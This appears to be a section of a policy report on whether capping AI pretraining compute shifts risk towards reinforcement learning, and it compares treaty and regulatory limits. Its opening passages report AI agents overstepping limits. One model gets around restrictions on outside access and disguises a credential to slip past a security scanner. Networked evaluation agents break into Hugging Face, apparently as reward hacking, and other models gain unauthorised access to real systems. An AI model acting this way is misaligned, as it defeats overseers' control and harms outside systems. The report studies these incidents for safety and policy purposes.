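OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour, the model found a way around the restrictions on outside access and made one. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and disguised a credential so that a security scanner would miss it. It described this openly in its reasoning, so the reasoning was still useful to a monitor.

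In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, so the episode looks like large-scale reward hacking, though it happened during a test and not in training.

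Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers gave it internet access on purpose. Anthropic had deliberately left the models' cyber safeguards off in all of these tests, so the incidents don't show how often its commercial products would do the same.

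None of these incidents isolates the effect of RL, which would require comparing two copies of one base model in the same test environment, one trained with RL on long tasks and one without. Anthropic does treat RL as part of the cause. In its later assessment, it says that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that reward hacking in RL becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour.

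### The pauses of August 2026

Both companies responded by stopping some of their RL. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, together with new security measures. The pause covered RL meant to prepare its latest models for release, and the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on the two kinds of work it considered riskiest, internal use of frontier models and frontier RL training runs. Many jobs involving GPT-6 Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety research.

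About two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped using the higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks and also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Most RL had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause.

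These choices are better evidence of where the companies saw danger than a general statement would be, since stopping RL delays products. But the companies may have had a fairly specific danger in mind. An agent in RL can run programs and may find a way out of its test environment, whereas a model in pretraining can't act on another computer. A company worried about the next few weeks would pause RL first, even if it thought pretraining mattered more for a model's eventual abilities.

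By November, Anthropic was also delaying pretraining. Mynavi News reported that the company was reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data together as part of its work on making models behave as intended.

### The case for worrying more about pretraining

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining and that RL draws out abilities the model already has. For example, GPT-4 could already reason step by step somewhat usefully, which led OpenAI to train that ability deliberately in its reasoning models. He also expects models at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70 to be harder to audit for bad intentions and more aware of when someone is testing them. If he is right, a cap on pretraining would limit a serious source of danger even if every company spent the savings on RL, and agents trained on today's base models would eventually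 stop improving.

Cursor's results are a partial exception. During RL on Composer 2, both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model could solve a wider range of problems. This still fits Pachocki's view if the base model could already solve those problems very occasionally.

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that RL uses compute inefficiently, which gives another reason to doubt that RL could replace pretraining. In a reply, Epoch AI points out that public data on RL scaling are thin and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. Slow returns would make a shift to RL less dangerous, but they could also lead companies to use more compute to get the same gain.

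RL can also teach a model restraint. OpenAI found that its long-running model got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training it to remember them kept it behaving as intended for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that tracks a whole task and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the missed ones to be minor. It gives no counts. The replays tested the training and the monitor together, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed.

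Cursor has a way to correct a single bad step inside a long attempt:

1. It finds the point where the agent went wrong and inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the tools that exist.
2. The model, with the hint in view, assigns new probabilities to what it might do next.
3. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the hint, towards the new ones for that step only.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could also discourage an agent from ignoring a restriction if someone notices the violation, but misbehaviour that goes unnoticed would still earn reward. Whether more RL makes agents more or less safe depends heavily on what developers reward and how well they monitor the agents, and a cap on pretraining compute alone would regulate neither.

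### How much of the shift would a cap cause?

Suppose that without a cap, RL would take a share *s* of the compute a company uses for final training runs, and pretraining the rest. If a cap moved all the pretraining compute to RL and the total stayed the same, RL compute would grow by a factor of:

largest increase in RL = 1 ÷ s

Before reasoning models, RL took about 1% of training compute, so a cap could in principle have increased RL compute a hundredfold if companies had moved all their pretraining compute to it. If RL and pretraining now take equal shares, RL compute could at most double. Shen and colleagues calculated the best splits from their chess experiments, and the highest RL share among them was 28%. At that share, RL compute could grow by a factor of at most about 3.6.

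A factor of two is small next to the tenfold and twentyfold increases that companies made by choice. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same number of points, a doubling adds only about 30% as many. The actual increase should usually be less than twofold, because companies could still pretrain up to the cap and would use some of the freed chips for customers, experiments or safety work. But a company could also more than double its RL compute by raising its total budget, which might be justified if each base model stays in use longer.

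At a company that had reused one base model for several years, most of the growth in RL would probably have happened anyway, and a cap would mainly stop the company from returning to pretraining. The effect on RL could be much larger at a company that had just started scaling up pretraining again, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2026. If RL would otherwise take only a tenth of such a company's training compute, a cap could increase the compute spent on RL as much as tenfold.

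## Would limits on post-training or existing models remove the advantage?

The argument for incumbent advantage depends on owners being allowed to keep their existing models and improve them freely after pretraining. Regulators could change either condition. A limit on post-training would mostly stop an incumbent's lead from growing, but the incumbent would still have the stronger base model. Taking models that exceed the pretraining cap out of service would remove the base-model gap but deprive customers of useful products. The effect of either measure depends heavily on how regulators treat compute that a company used before the rule began.

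### One total for all training

Regulators could set one limit on all the compute used to train a model, at every stage. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes banning the development of AI systems above a single agreed compute threshold. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests a starting limit of 10^27 FLOP. Under his proposal, a fine-tuned model's total includes the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of data, and a distilled model's total includes its teacher's training. Trial models that people examine and discard don't count toward the total.

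With a single total, a company gains nothing by relabelling pretraining as something else. But suppose an incumbent owns a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and regulators set the total at 10^26. The result depends on whether the total includes past compute:

| Limit | What the incumbent may add to its old model | What an entrant may use for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP on pretraining only | Unlimited post-training | 10^26 of pretraining and unlimited post-training |
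| 10^26 in total, ignoring past compute | 10^26 | 10^26 for both stages together |
| 10^26 in total, including past compute | Nothing | 10^26 for both stages together |

If regulators ignore past compute, the incumbent can put the full 10^26 FLOP into reinforcement learning (RL) on its old model. The entrant has to fit both a base model and its RL into the same amount. If it uses 28% for RL, the highest share in Shen and colleagues' chess results, that leaves it 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for RL. The incumbent would have 3.6 times as much RL compute and a base model trained with about seven times as much compute. A well-funded entrant could do worse under this rule than under a pretraining-only cap, which would let it use all 10^26 FLOP on the base model and then match the incumbent's spending on RL.

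If past compute counts toward the limit, the old model is already 4 × 10^26 FLOP over it, so the incumbent can't train it further with RL and can improve it only through longer reasoning and better scaffolding. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an entrant could match the old model in about 18 months. The incumbent could also train a new model, but only under the same limit as everyone else.

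Freezing a model also prevents the company that owns it from updating its knowledge or training away a newly discovered fault. Regulators could allow a small amount of compute for safety fixes, but they would then have to check that the company wasn't using it to improve the model in other ways.

The limit Aguirre proposed in his March 2025 essay was higher than the compute used for any model that existed then, so no developer would have started above it. However, he would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year and the limit fell threefold to match, entrants would never get closer to an exempt model above the limit.

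### A separate limit on post-training

Regulators can avoid the problem of past compute by giving post-training its own allowance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) wrote a draft treaty that does this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that could destroy humanity. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP.

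The draft counts any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, so an incumbent couldn't resume pretraining its old base under the larger pretraining allowance. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so they think it is feasible to prevent large modifications but not to stop people from using the models.

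The post-training limit is very low by current standards. If GPU-hours are a fair guide to FLOP, the final post-training runs for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit. If xAI's Grok 4 took 10^26 FLOP and RL accounted for half, its RL run used 500 times what the draft would allow.

A fixed allowance also restricts large models more than small ones. In RL, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate and train on each token. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, 10^23 FLOP allows about 6 million attempts. A model that uses 20 billion weights per token could make about 31 million, which would help an entrant with a smaller model partly catch up.

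The base-model gap, however, would be enormous. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP used 500 times the compute that the draft permits for a new one. If training efficiency tripled every year, an entrant would need nearly six years to match it. The draft also prohibits most research that would make training more efficient, so if the prohibition worked, the wait could last as long as the agreement, potentially decades. During that time, only competition from one another and from open-weight models would reduce the scarcity value of the strongest closed models. Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent a catastrophe, so they may well accept this. A government that wanted to help entrants would have to raise the limit on new training or drop the ban on research.

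Companies could also split their post-training into several runs, because the draft's limits apply to each run separately. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that owners could keep without monitoring, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which is the reporting threshold. Over a year, they could complete 50 runs just below that threshold, totaling almost 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This would work only for models small enough to train on 16 chips, but it shows why the allowance should cover all the post-training that a model and its descendants receive.

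Regulators would also have to say whether the compute used to generate a model's attempts during RL counts toward the limit. The draft's definition of a training run includes RL but doesn't mention generating attempts, which takes most of the compute in RL. If only the weight updates counted, a developer could do several times as much RL within the same limit.

Enforcing these limits would be intrusive. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a company would have to give officials all its training code and supervised access to its data, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would let officials authorise exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

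### A limit on inference

Even if post-training were limited, an incumbent could get more from its old model by using more compute per answer. Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system may run, starting at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At that rate, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token could generate about 500 million tokens a second.

This limit would hardly affect ordinary customers. It could affect a company's internal research, because Aguirre counts every computation that could have influenced an output. A thousand agents that exchanged results would probably count as one system, while agents answering unrelated customers would be separate systems. Incumbents would reach the limit first because they own the largest clusters, but 100,000 chips working together is still far more than most entrants can afford.

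A tighter limit on inference could hurt entrants, since they may need more compute per answer to make up for a weaker base model. In the earlier example of a weak and a strong model with a reliable checker, the weak model catches up only after hundreds of attempts. If regulators allowed each model 10 attempts, the weak one would succeed 18% of the time and the strong one 89%. Even if the weak model used a third as much compute per attempt and could therefore make 30 attempts, it would succeed only 45% of the time.

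Inference is also harder to police than training. Scher and colleagues leave existing models free to run, partly because controls on inference would require more invasive measures. They note that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables to prevent training while still allowing inference. Slow cables wouldn't help an inspector distinguish harmless inference from prohibited inference. Aguirre would build meters into the chips and require the chips to get regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. He expects objections over privacy and surveillance, and concedes that such national control resembles a nationalisation of computation.

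Ansari considered 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, and judged that 15 already had some commercial technology behind them, assuming the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

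Regulators could instead restrict what companies use their models for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. If an incumbent put the model on sale during the wait, rivals could start using it for research on the same day as the incumbent's own researchers, provided the terms of sale allowed that. A model that the incumbent never sold would still give it an advantage. If more RL restarted the wait, the rule would also discourage constant small improvements to research models.

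### Ending the exemption for existing models

If regulators barred companies from using any model above the cap, incumbents and entrants would both have to build their products on base models within it. Aguirre's essay gives two versions of his limit, which treat existing models differently. In his example of how to introduce the limit, the US government asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, so a company could keep using a model that had already passed it. His table of safety standards also prohibits deploying any model above the limit, with no exception for older ones, so the company would have to withdraw that model.

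An incumbent would still have its chips, engineers, customers and unpublished methods, so it might well train the best permitted model. Aguirre's counting rule would stop it from using a smaller model distilled from the old one.

Customers would lose less if the rule took effect later. With the same model, cap and yearly progress as before, the incumbent could train a permitted replacement of equal strength after about 18 months. If a government let the exemption expire then, customers would lose little, but an entrant with the same methods could match the old model by that time anyway. An earlier deadline would help entrants more, but at a greater loss to customers. Governments could avoid that loss by making owners license or publish the old weights, but this would spread the oversized model more widely.

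Inspectors could fairly easily see whether a company had stopped selling an old model, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the company was still using the model for its own research or had kept a hidden copy. Published weights are harder still to withdraw. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2.5 takes up about 1,040 gigabytes, and 16 H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with those chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could therefore run a model that size on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. A ban on oversized models could remove the closed ones while people kept using the open ones.

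### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulators should focus on large AI developers. The rules would apply to a company if it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. American governments already regulate banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe this approach suits AI because a system's abilities increasingly depend on scaffolding and the compute used to run it, as well as on the model. Regulators could also cover activities that have little to do with any single model, such as how a company protects its secret algorithms.

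Such a rule would avoid disputes over where pretraining ends, but it wouldn't by itself reduce an incumbent's advantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a way to decide which companies to regulate but leave open what those companies must do. If the rule imposed only safety duties, an incumbent could still improve its model. Small entrants would initially be exempt, but a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a competing base model would probably qualify as a large developer too.

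Regulators could combine this approach with a limit on the compute each company may use. In the scheme Barnett describes, they would allow each developer a set number of operations per period, enforce the limit through cloud providers or counters on the chips, and renew the allowance at regular intervals or after an audit. His example is 10^21 FLOP a month, but the method would work at any scale.

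Suppose each company may use 10^26 FLOP a year for all its training. In the first year, the incumbent puts everything into RL on its old base, while the entrant uses 72% to build a base and has 2.8 × 10^25 left for RL. In the second year, the entrant has its base, so both companies can put the full 10^26 into RL. The incumbent's advantage in cumulative RL compute falls from 3.6 times to about 1.6 times. Under a fixed total per model that ignored past compute, the advantage would have stayed at 3.6 times.

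The entrant's base would still be weaker, but a yearly budget doesn't limit the total compute used for a single model. The entrant could spread one pretraining run over several years' allowances and eventually match the old model, sooner if its methods improved. An incumbent could also keep training a larger model year after year, so a government would need a second rule to limit how capable any one model became. Regulators would also have to combine the budgets of companies under common ownership, or an incumbent could multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.
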